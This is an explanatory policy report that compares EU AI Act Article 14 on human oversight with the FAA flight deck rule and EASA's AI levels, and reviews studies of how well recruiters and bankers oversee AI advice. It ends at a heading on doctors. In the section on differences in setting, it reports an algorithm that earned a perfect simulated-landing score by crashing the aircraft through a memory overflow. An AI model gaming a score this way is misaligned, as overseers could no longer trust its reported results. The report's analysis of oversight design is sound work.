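Article 14 regulates the product, but decisions made with it may also fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. In December 2023 the Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German agency whose credit scores lenders use. The test was whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, regardless of whether an employee had real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 when Articles 14 and 26 have been complied with. An employer with well-trained recruiters and an excellent screen could therefore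 still fall under Article 22 if the scores in effect determine who is rejected. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make the exception for contracts easier to use.

US federal policy regulates the agency that uses the AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. These included human oversight, training for operators, and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency had to stop using a system that did not follow these practices, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum did not cover private employers, and it applied to software companies only through their contracts with agencies.

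South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach because it applies to private companies and covers high-impact uses such as recruitment and lending. It requires businesses that develop or offer such systems to have people manage and supervise them. The Act does not list what those people must be able to do, so it leaves even more to secondary rules and guidance than Article 14 does.

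## Where do the two rules agree, and where do they ask for different things?

The flight deck rule and Article 14 overlap most on what people need to step in, and differ most on whose mistakes are to be corrected. The table compares *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, with the European Commission's text of Article 14. It also includes two neighbouring aviation rules, 25.1309(c) and 25.1322, which cover faults in the aircraft's systems.

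| Subject | Aviation | Article 14 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Manufacturer "must show" that trained crews can safely do every task | Provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Partial |
| Information | (a): what the crew needs for its tasks | 4(a): enough to understand the system's limits and monitor it | Close |
| Interpretation | (b)(1): clear, unambiguous and suitably precise | 4(c): overseers can interpret the output correctly | Close |
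| Ease of access | (b)(2): suits the urgency, frequency and duration of the task | No counterpart | None |
| Feedback | (b)(3): the crew can tell what its actions have done | No counterpart | None |
| Predictability | (c)(1): predictable, unambiguous behaviour | 4(a): an understanding of capacities and limits | Partial |
| Intervention | (c)(2): the crew can intervene in a way that suits the task | 4(d) and 4(e): overseers can override, reverse or stop | Close |
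| Safe state | Guidance on (d): the crew can return the aircraft to a safe state | 4(e): the system can halt in a safe state | Close |
| The user's errors | (d): means of managing errors that crews can be expected to make | 4(b): awareness of automation bias | Partial |
| The system's faults | 25.1309(c) and 25.1322: timely information and alerts | 4(a): overseers can detect and address anomalies | Partial |
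| Number of people | A separate rule, 25.1523, governs the minimum crew | 5: two people must confirm a remote biometric match | Slight |
| Qualifications | "To the extent practicable", in (d) only | "As appropriate and proportionate", for all five abilities | Partial |

A design that satisfied one rule's requirements on information, interpretation, intervention and a safe state would also meet much of what the other rule requires in those areas. But many AI systems can reach a safe state more easily than an airliner can. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so the crew has to keep flying it while dealing with the problem. Recruitment software can usually stop with little disruption if it hasn't already sent the rejections.

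Article 14 has no equivalent to paragraphs (b)(2) and (b)(3) of the aviation rule. If an override took eight clicks, or changed the score on the recruiter's screen but not the list that reaches the hiring manager, the defect would not clearly breach any of Article 14's five points. A regulator would have to rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

The qualifications also give an AI provider more room to argue, because it can claim that any of the five abilities would be disproportionate, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can argue impracticability only for error management. The opening lines of the flight deck rule put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Article 14 sets out how providers must design a system, and other parts of the Act cover proof.

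### Whose error is it?

At Strasbourg, the autopilot was almost certainly following its instruction, and the instruction was wrong. This was an operator error, in which a person gives a wrong instruction to a machine that works as designed. On the 737 MAX, the crews had to deal with software that was responding to a false sensor reading. This was a system error, in which the machine does the wrong thing without the user causing it.

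Paragraph (d) of the flight deck rule concerns operator errors, while Article 14 mainly concerns system errors, since most of its five points are about noticing that the system has gone wrong and overruling or stopping it. If the system misreads a diploma, that is a system error, so the recruiter's position is more like the MAX pilots' than the Strasbourg crew's.

A software error and a human error can occur together, as when the recruiter accepts the wrong score of 22. The FAA applies paragraph (d) to a crew that dismisses a genuine alert as a nuisance. The paragraph would likewise cover a recruiter who accepts a wrong score, if the screen's design made acceptance more likely.

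Overseers can also overrule a system that was right. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *m* the share of those that the overseer misses, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

*e × m + (1 − e) × w*

Suppose that software scores 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. Recruiters catch 60% of those errors but wrongly change 4% of the correct scores:

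*0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.058*

This leaves 58 wrong scores, eight more than if nobody had intervened, even though the recruiters caught most of the software's mistakes. The figures are invented, but they show why catching errors is not enough. Article 14's five points deal mainly with *m*, although overseers who interpret outputs correctly should also make fewer bad changes. Paragraph (d) would cover both kinds of mistake, because both can result from how a person interacts with the equipment.

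### Paragraph (c) and the rules on alerts

Paragraph (c) and the rules on warnings and alerts are the closer aviation parallels for system errors. Under the FAA's guidance on paragraph (c), a crew must be able to recognise that it needs to act, choose an action, take it and monitor the response. Article 14 covers the first three steps reasonably well, but none of its points requires that overseers be able to check whether an intervention worked.

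Regulation 25.1309(c) covers unsafe conditions in the aircraft's systems. The older wording, which appears in a collection of requirements from the US Department of Transportation (2013), called for warnings that enabled the crew to take corrective action. It also required manufacturers to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. The FAA (2024) broadened "warning information" to "information" and added that it must be timely. A manufacturer can now rely on the aircraft's natural feel instead of a warning light if the manufacturer shows that this will alert pilots soon enough to act.

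Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), an alert must enable the crew to identify what is wrong and determine what to do about it, if anything. A "warning" requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A "caution" also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An "advisory" requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, for example through a light and a sound, and every alert must disappear once the condition ends.

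Ranking alerts by urgency would be useful to recruiters too, though they don't need audible alarms. An alert that the software could not read a diploma might be a caution if the rejection goes out tomorrow, while a note that accuracy is lower for two-column CVs might be an advisory. Aircraft manufacturers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, but Article 14 has no equivalent duty. A provider could therefore flag half of all files as doubtful and claim to have helped the overseer detect anomalies.

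The main difference is that the aviation rules require the aircraft to inform the crew of certain faults, while Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to detect them. Another of the FAA's 2024 changes requires an alert when a flight control system enters a mode that significantly degrades how the aircraft handles. An equivalent rule for recruitment software would require it to alert the recruiter whenever it scores a kind of file it handles badly.

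This parallel works only for faults that a system can detect. An aircraft can compare two sensors, but software may misread a diploma without detecting a problem. The provider could have a second program read each file and flag disagreements, although both programs might misread the same layout. To catch the remaining errors, the recruiter depends on what the ordinary screen shows, as a pilot does after selecting a valid but wrong altitude.

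### What is the person there to do?

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the machine breaks down, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, bearing responsibility, slowing the process down and preserving a job.

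The powers a person needs depend on their role. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs none, but someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its result, but may not need the power to change it.

The flight deck rule assumes that pilots operate the aircraft, correct errors and take over when equipment fails. Article 14 is less definite about the human's role. Crootof and colleagues inferred from the 2021 draft that the role was a mixture of correcting errors and protecting dignity, and the draft's statement of purpose is almost unchanged in the final text. A recruiter who writes a considerate letter to every rejected applicant may protect their dignity but still miss a diploma that the system misread. The evidence a provider should produce therefore depends on which role it has given the recruiter.

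The roles also differ in how often the person acts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes people "in the loop", who take part in a system's normal operation, from people "on the loop", who supervise and intervene only when necessary. A recruiter who must approve each rejection is in the loop, while a pilot watching an autopilot is on the loop. Article 14 applies the same five points to both, although the recruiter may fail by approving too quickly and the pilot by not watching.

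Crootof and colleagues also describe what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that a system will have the strengths of both if machines get the tasks that need speed and consistency, and people get the tasks that need flexibility and an understanding of context. But automation changes the person's job, and may leave them with the long spells of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about.

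One of their examples is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had learned to distrust an error-prone navigation system and was using it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The failure arose from how the crew and the system had adapted to each other, so a list of human and machine strengths would not have predicted it.

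Someone still has to divide the work, and such lists are a reasonable way to propose a division, but the proposal then needs testing. The FAA's guidance in effect requires this, since the manufacturer must show that crews can be expected to complete their assigned tasks without excessive workload.

Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud shows how much can depend on that step. Crootof and colleagues report an audit that found 93% of the software's fraud findings were wrong when nobody reviewed them, and 44% were wrong when somebody did. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the reviewers helped. But a process that was wrong almost half the time would have met a rule that only required a human reviewer.

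### Do the differences in setting defeat the comparison?

Pilots can usually learn what an autopilot will do in each mode, but nobody can learn in the same way what score an AI system will give every possible CV. AI systems can also produce solutions that nobody intended. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that had to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier as gently as possible. It got a perfect score by crashing the aircraft, because an enormous force overflowed the program's memory and registered as a very small one.

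Paragraph (c)(1) therefore cannot apply to individual scores, but it can apply to the system's general behaviour. A provider could show that recruiters know which kinds of files cause trouble and what the software does when it can't read one. Aviation has a precedent for errors that nobody can foresee. Manufacturers generally could not prove that a jammed flight control was extremely improbable. The FAA's 2024 rule requires them to assume that a jam will happen and show that the aircraft can still land safely, with an exception for jams just before touchdown. An AI provider could likewise assume that some scores will be wrong and show that recruiters catch them. Unpredictability therefore changes what the provider must show. However, if the provider can't describe the system's weaknesses even in general terms, the system could not meet paragraph (c)(1).

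AI overseers are not licensed as pilots are, which also changes the evidence a provider needs, but the comparison still holds. American rules for medical devices already deal with this problem. Crootof and colleagues explain that makers of certain devices must test whether the design and labelling are sufficient for effective use by the "intended user". An AI provider could similarly specify who may oversee its system and test it on the least experienced people who qualify. This is more work than an aircraft manufacturer faces, because aviation law guarantees a level of competence in pilots that the AI provider has to establish for itself.

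The variety of workplaces is a more serious obstacle. An aircraft manufacturer knows what other equipment is on the flight deck, but a software company does not know what other programs a recruiter uses or how many files the employer assigns. The employer may also discourage people from using the override. Crootof and colleagues describe a risk score that many US states require doctors to consult before prescribing opioids. The company that makes it insists that doctors remain free to disagree, but a doctor who does so risks prosecution for overprescribing, and better screen design would not remove that pressure.

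No single test by the provider can therefore establish that oversight will work everywhere. The provider can show that it works within stated limits, such as a maximum number of files an hour, and the deployer would then have to show that it stays within them. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for making nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The final Act gives deployers more duties but still divides the responsibility. On this point, the comparison with aviation holds only if both the provider and the deployer have to produce evidence.

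A plane crash is obvious, but a rejected applicant may never learn that the software misread a diploma. If the question has a factual answer, evidence is still available, but the employer would have to look for mistakes rather than wait for complaints, for instance by having someone reread a sample of rejected applications.

The comparison fails for harms that people cannot agree how to identify. Everyone involved in certifying an aircraft wants it to land safely, but recruiters, applicants and courts may disagree about whether a ranking is fair, and some people object to a machine judging them even when its judgement is correct. Crootof and colleagues ask how anyone could verify that an overseer is protecting rights of this kind, and why one overseer's idea of fairness should decide the matter. Aviation's methods can show whether a recruiter notices a misread diploma, but not whether the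 applicant received the respect they were owed.

### An applicant-ranking system under the flight deck rule

If the maker of the recruitment software had to satisfy the four paragraphs of the flight deck rule, it would begin by stating what the software is for. "Supports better hiring decisions" would probably be too vague, like "enhance situation awareness". A better statement would be that recruiters use the scores to choose about 15 of 150 applicants for interview, and read the full file of anyone whose score the software marks as doubtful. The FAA also expects manufacturers to consider what other information the crew will use and what abilities the design assumes the crew has. Here the maker might be assuming that recruiters can recognise a foreign degree.

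Under paragraph (a), the maker would list every task, including reading the ranking, correcting a misread file and withdrawing a rejection, and show that the recruiter has the controls and information for each. If the maker also expects recruiters to correct bias, recruiters would need to see how the software treats whole groups of applicants. Crootof and colleagues point out that algorithms rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for qualities such as being a good employee, and that a proxy can be inaccurate or even illegal. A recruiter looking at one file at a time might never notice a bad proxy, because each score could seem reasonable.

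Under paragraph (b), a score from 0 to 100 may be too precise. If converting the same CV to another layout can move its score by eight points, the difference between 61 and 64 means nothing, and three broad bands would be less misleading. Recruiters should be able to find the diploma quickly, because they need it often. They should also be able to see that correcting a score has changed the shortlist and stopped the rejection.

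Under paragraph (c), recruiters should know what happens to a file the software can't read. It might get a low score, an average score or no score, and a recruiter who guesses wrong will misjudge the applicant. The FAA's guidance gives the example of a display that removes its steering cues when the data behind them are invalid. The software could likewise show no score when it can't read the qualifications. To intervene in a way that suits the task, recruiters would need to be able to hold all the rejections while someone investigates, as well as change a single score.

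Paragraph (d) would require the maker to consider the recruiter's mistakes. A recruiter might mark five years' experience as "required" instead of "preferred" and exclude 40 people without noticing. The software could show how many people the setting would exclude before applying it and let the recruiter undo it, a feature the FAA expects the rule to encourage. The maker would also have to deal with recruiters who accept wrong scores or overrule correct ones.

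The maker would then owe the following evidence, none of which Article 14 explicitly requires:

- a list of the recruiter's tasks, with the maker's assumptions about skill, workload and other software
- measurements showing that the scores are stable enough to justify their precision
- a trial of whether typical recruiters understand what a low score or a missing score means
- a trial of whether they find and correct wrong scores at a realistic pace, without spoiling too many correct ones
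- a demonstration that a correction reaches the shortlist and stops the rejection in time
- a record of the mistakes recruiters made in trials, with the design's answer to each

A court might read some of this into the word "effectively", or into the duties to test and inform in Articles 9 and 13. The flight deck rule would make the maker address every item before approval, although the maker and the authority could agree on simpler evidence for some. But the rule would not require the ranking itself to be accurate or fair. A maker could satisfy every item with software that ranks applicants badly, as long as recruiters could see and correct the bad rankings.

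## How is aviation applying AI oversight duties to its own AI systems?

Article 14 affects AI in an airliner's cockpit only through aviation rules, which the EU must write with the AI Act's requirements in mind. EASA published its first proposal for such rules in November 2025 and was still working on them in September 2026. In the meantime, a manufacturer that wants to put AI on a flight deck has to meet the flight deck rule and any special conditions that EASA sets for the project.

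### The route through aviation law

The AI Act splits the products that EU law already regulates into two groups. Makers of products in the first group, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The second group is mostly transport, including aviation. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to this group, and Article 14 is not one of them.

Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must now take into account the section of the Act that contains Article 14. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in recital 44 that the Commission should do this based on the technical and regulatory features of aviation, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures.

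"Take into account" is weaker than "comply with". The same regulation is stricter for machinery, where the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the relevant AI Act requirements, give a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation has no such deadline. The Commission could probably depart from a detail of Article 14 for a good aviation reason, but it could not ignore the article.

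Article 108 also leaves out the duties of deployers, because these are set out in Article 26, which is in a different section of the Act. This omission matters less in aviation than it would elsewhere, since separate rules already cover airlines and crew training.

Article 108 had missed several parts of the aviation regulation, so the 2026 regulation added the same duty to seven more of that regulation's articles, in areas such as air operations and aerodromes. Recital 44 calls this a "technical correction". Article 108 itself has applied since 27 July 2026, well before the high-risk requirements it refers to.

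The new definition of "safety component" could matter more to the maker of a cockpit assistant. It covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. Recital 7 excludes systems that only assist the user from the first half of this definition. A manufacturer might therefore argue that its assistant is not a safety component, but the second half would still cover an assistant whose bad advice could endanger the aircraft. Software that suggests radio frequencies might fall outside the definition if the crew would quickly notice a wrong frequency because nobody answered, but the flight deck rule would still apply to it.

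### Levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much of the work and authority a person keeps. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for the heads of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest guidance, explains how the agency subdivides them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
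|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it | Sorting sensor data |
| 1A | Improves what the person can perceive | Decides and acts | Highlighting nearby aircraft on a camera image |
| 1B | Helps the person choose | Decides and acts | Ranking airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help with the person's goal | Oversees it and can override | Loading the route to the airport the pilot chose |
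| 2B | Works with the person on a shared goal | Oversees it and can override | Replanning the diversion with the crew as the weather changes |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted | A cargo aircraft with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Is not involved | A cargo drone with no supervisor |

An ordinary autopilot is not on this scale, because it follows rules that people wrote and does not infer its own. Recruitment software that ranks applicants would be at Level 1B.

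The scale measures authority, so a low level doesn't mean that oversight will be easy. At Level 1B, the pilot formally makes every decision but may still accept bad advice for the same reasons that a recruiter accepts a wrong score.

### EASA's first proposal

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the section of the AI Act that includes Article 14. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data. Its main subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

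AI assurance means evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions its makers built it for. A system that recognises runways, for example, might be limited to paved runways in daylight. Engineers can trace conventional aircraft software back to written requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes largely from its training data. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the data represent the domain and that the system performs well on cases not in the training data.

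In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA said of human factors that explanations and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, added that applicants would have to carry out a full risk assessment, covering AI-specific hazards as well as ordinary failures, before seeking authorisation.

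The proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function can be at first, and it bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. A manufacturer may still retrain a system, but must introduce the new version through a controlled and documented process. This also helps pilots oversee the system, because they can rely on what they have learned about its weaknesses until the next update. If the system changed every night, their training could become outdated without anyone noticing.

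The proposal does not amend the flight deck rule, CS 25.1302. CAE pointed out that the proposal creates a general framework and leaves the rules for each field unchanged. A second proposal is supposed to connect the framework to those rules. EASA's terms of reference for the project list all related certification specifications and their guidance for amendment, which should include the large aeroplane specifications that contain CS 25.1302. A sensible link would let one simulator trial count towards both sets of requirements, since both concern whether the crew can understand the equipment and intervene.

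EASA had promised that second proposal for 2026. In September, EASA's list of recent AI work did not include the proposal, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still working to apply the framework to individual fields.

Manufacturers are already seeing some effects, as they did when European authorities applied their interim human factors policy to the A380. EASA's concept papers on AI set out what the agency is likely to expect from manufacturers before there is a rule. EASA says it applies these papers to certification projects through special conditions. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might be for systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

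### Why a person "in the loop" is not enough

In its September 2026 paper, EASA told other authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asked for a "clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery". It also suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing might have had to abandon its four-second assumption if someone had pressed it on that point.

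EASA goes further than Article 14. It also wants applicants to address how the system alerts people, and it warns that operators may trust the system too little as well as too much. But the September paper is advice, and EASA said it was not asking other countries to copy its model.

EASA applies a related idea to AI tools that companies use on the ground. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to overstate their checking. Suppose a maintenance firm uses AI to find cracks in photographs, and an engineer approves 300 of its results in a shift. The authority would need to know whether the engineer is examining the photographs or only approving the results.

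### What the maker of a cockpit assistant would have to show

An AI assistant might help crews choose an airport when they cannot land at their destination. In one hypothetical case, a storm closes the destination, and the assistant recommends airport B because it has a long runway. But construction has closed half of that runway since the assistant last received data. The crew makes the final choice, so this is a Level 1B system.

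EASA has not finalized its specifications, but its September questions and earlier guidance indicate what the maker would have to address. EASA's second concept paper, published in March 2024, has separate sections on explanations for the user, teamwork between people and AI, managing errors, and managing failures.

The maker would first describe the assistant's purpose, the decisions it may influence, its limits and the uses crews should avoid. One limit might be that it has no data on runway closures less than a day old.

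**Explanations.** EASA distinguishes the explanation a user needs during operation from the more technical one that engineers and accident investigators need. A pilot needs to see that the assistant ranked airport B first because of its runway, and that the runway data are 19 hours old. The maker could use simulator tests to show that crews can tell why the assistant ranked B first and notice when that reason no longer holds. Asking pilots whether they found the explanation helpful would not be enough, because a persuasive explanation could make them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

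The maker could test for over-reliance by giving the same diversion to crews with and without the assistant. Suppose 18 of 20 crews choose a suitable airport on their own, but only 12 of 20 do so after the assistant wrongly recommends airport B. The bad advice has reduced good decisions from 90% to 60%. The maker would also need runs in which the recommendation is right, because crews that ignored the assistant completely would do well when it was wrong. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by EASA representative Waller, shows the agency moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to human factors. That seems right, because a trial can measure over-reliance, whereas an ethics assessment might produce only a written assurance.

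Overriding the assistant is easy at Level 1B, since the crew can pick another airport. If the assistant also loaded the route into the flight computer, it would be at Level 2. The maker would then have to show that the crew can stop the loading halfway through and can tell which route the aircraft will follow afterwards.

**Recovery.** Suppose the crew turns towards B, which is 25 minutes away, with fuel for 60 minutes beyond the required reserve. The only other suitable airport, C, is 40 minutes away in the opposite direction. After *t* minutes, C is 40 + *t* minutes away and the aircraft has 60 − *t* minutes of fuel left. Ignoring wind, the crew can still reach C without using the reserve if:

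*40 + t ≤ 60 − t*

This makes *t* at most 10 minutes. The override still works after 15 minutes, but using it then would cut into the reserve. The maker would have to show that crews notice the closed runway within 10 minutes, or redesign the assistant to check for closures before recommending B and to show how long the alternative remains available.

The flight deck rule would already require much of this. Paragraph (c) covers intervention, and paragraph (d) covers a crew that wrongly accepts the recommendation. The AI specifications would also require evidence about the training data and the declared domain, as well as monitoring after the assistant enters service. They would require more explicitly that the assistant give reasons. Under paragraph (b), "Recommended: B" might count as clear and unambiguous even if the crew did not know why the assistant chose B.

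### When nobody is watching

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds guidance on Level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or not present at all. It also covers more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

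mefby describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the watching in place of a person. According to mefby, EASA designed both to satisfy the requirement of effective human oversight in Article 14.

Remote oversight could satisfy the human oversight requirement in some cases, but it depends heavily on the alert. If the AI misidentifies a runway without detecting a problem, the supervisor receives no alert. When an alert does come, the supervisor has to work out what is happening on an aircraft they were not following, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. A manufacturer would have to show that the supervisor has enough time.

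Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system. Monitoring by a second computer is a different safeguard, even though it may work better than a tired supervisor and may be the only option for a decision that takes half a second. The words "take into account" may give the EU room to accept it in aviation, and it would be clearer to say openly that at Level 3B a technical safeguard replaces human oversight.

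The draft would also let EASA lower the required level of assurance by one step if a manufacturer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, which EASA calls a "net safety benefit". mefby reports that an EASA board would decide each case, and that the reduction would not be available where a failure could be catastrophic. The idea corrects a bias in certification, which usually counts the harm a system might cause but not the accidents it might prevent. But an estimate of the benefit may assume that pilots will catch the system's mistakes, so the manufacturer should have to test that assumption before getting the reduction.

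### What pilots and companies want

In their December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) say AI should offer pilots options and "never a fixed outcome". They want the AI to show how it selected the options and its level of confidence in them. They say the pilot should choose and start any action, and should be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

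This would in effect stop at Level 1, because a Level 2 system can act by itself. ECA told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It is partly concerned about liability. Pilots who share decisions with a system may act to protect themselves from blame rather than to get the best outcome. A pilot might follow a doubtful recommendation because ignoring it would be hard to justify if something went wrong, much like the doctors who feel unable to disagree with an opioid risk score.

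Offering a list of options suits a diversion, where the crew has minutes to decide. It is less suited to preventing a runway overrun, because a pilot about to land needs one clear warning. A list also does not prevent over-reliance, since a busy crew may take the first option.

ECA and IFALPA also reject "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace. Taken literally, this would exclude many neural networks. EASA accepts that nobody can check every possible behaviour of such a system and relies on declared limits, testing and monitoring. The two sides disagree about whether good performance within those limits can replace an understanding of how the system reaches its answers. For a pilot in flight it often can, provided the pilot knows when the aircraft has left the limits. The pilot associations have a stronger case on accident investigation. They want investigators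 to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed the crew, which would have helped after Strasbourg.

They are also sceptical of regulators' efforts to build trust in AI. They want "calibrated trust", which matches what a system can do, and say it should come from certification, understanding and training. Trusting a system too much is less safe than trusting it slightly too little, at least where crews have time to check.

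Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. He told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050. If he is right, EASA is writing specifications for Level 2 about a decade before the first approval. The flight deck rule, by contrast, came long after the automation that made it necessary.

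### The American approach

Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales, CAE and Amazon as members of the group that helped develop EASA's proposal. The FAA and EASA could therefore end up with similar requirements, as they did for the flight deck, although the FAA has no equivalent of Article 108 obliging it to consider an AI law.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA said it intends to work within existing certification processes where possible and to gain experience from lower-risk uses first. Like EASA, it distinguishes AI that finished learning before entering service from AI that continues to learn, because a system that keeps changing needs continuing assurance.

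The FAA also wants to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA's Level 2B treats the AI as something close to a teammate. If a manufacturer writes that the assistant "shares responsibility" for monitoring fuel, it may be unclear who has to notice when fuel is running low. Regulation 25.1302 avoids this problem because it is built around the crew's tasks, and it already applies to any AI that American manufacturers install for pilots to use.

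## How well do people oversee AI when it is measured?

People catch some of an AI system's mistakes and miss many. Researchers have measured this with recruiters, bankers, doctors and programmers, often by planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many the overseers find. Oversight clearly improved decisions in some of these studies and made them worse in others.

The recruiter can cause a bad result in three ways. They may not notice that the software misread a diploma. They may notice but defer to the score anyway, perhaps because overruling it means writing a justification. Or they may overrule a correct score. Many experiments record only the final decision, so it is hard to tell people who missed an error from people who saw it and deferred.

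### The 2024 baseline

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant difference. Adding AI can still help a weak human judge, even if the AI alone would have done better than the two together.

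The average also combines tasks with different results. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone did worse. Giving people the final decision lowered accuracy. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better on tasks where people outperform the AI. This fits Bainbridge's doubt about asking people to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

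Later research has mostly confirmed the average result. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, described in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Newer experiments reveal more about how oversight fails, because more of them use working professionals and planted errors.

### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports the experiment closest to the recruiter's case, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

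The applicants were real people. The "job" applicants had already spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the "loan" applicants had already decided how much of a sum to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat.

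The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups followed the advice equally often. Even when the advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

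The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared among those using the fair AI, while those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The overseers rejected a lot of useful advice but still let some of the bias through. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a machine) rather than automation bias.

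The result is awkward for a provider that hopes to satisfy Article 14 with a warning. The warning was clearly not enough, though the experiment can't show how much difference it made because nobody used the generic AI without it.

Adding up numbers does not represent a real job well, and the professionals earned only a few euros. They may also have reasonably doubted that someone's income predicts their skill at arithmetic. The AI may have been less accurate than it appeared, because the researchers did not test it on a separate group of applicants.

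Other hiring experiments have found much more deference. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. TechRepublic reported the result under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. In Kuhl and Bush's *When Bias Backfires* (2025), participants made 60 hiring decisions, some of them with biased advice. They followed it about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only 8 of the 294 noticed that it favoured one gender.

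The gap probably exists because overseers have no grounds for disagreeing with the AI when candidates are equal, so they follow its advice. The Joint Research Centre's applicants, by contrast, differed in ways the professionals cared about. How often people follow an AI therefore depends heavily on the cases they review, and a rate from one experiment won't transfer to another employer. This also means that a recruiter could defend each individual choice even though the choices together discriminate.

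### Doctors with wrong advice

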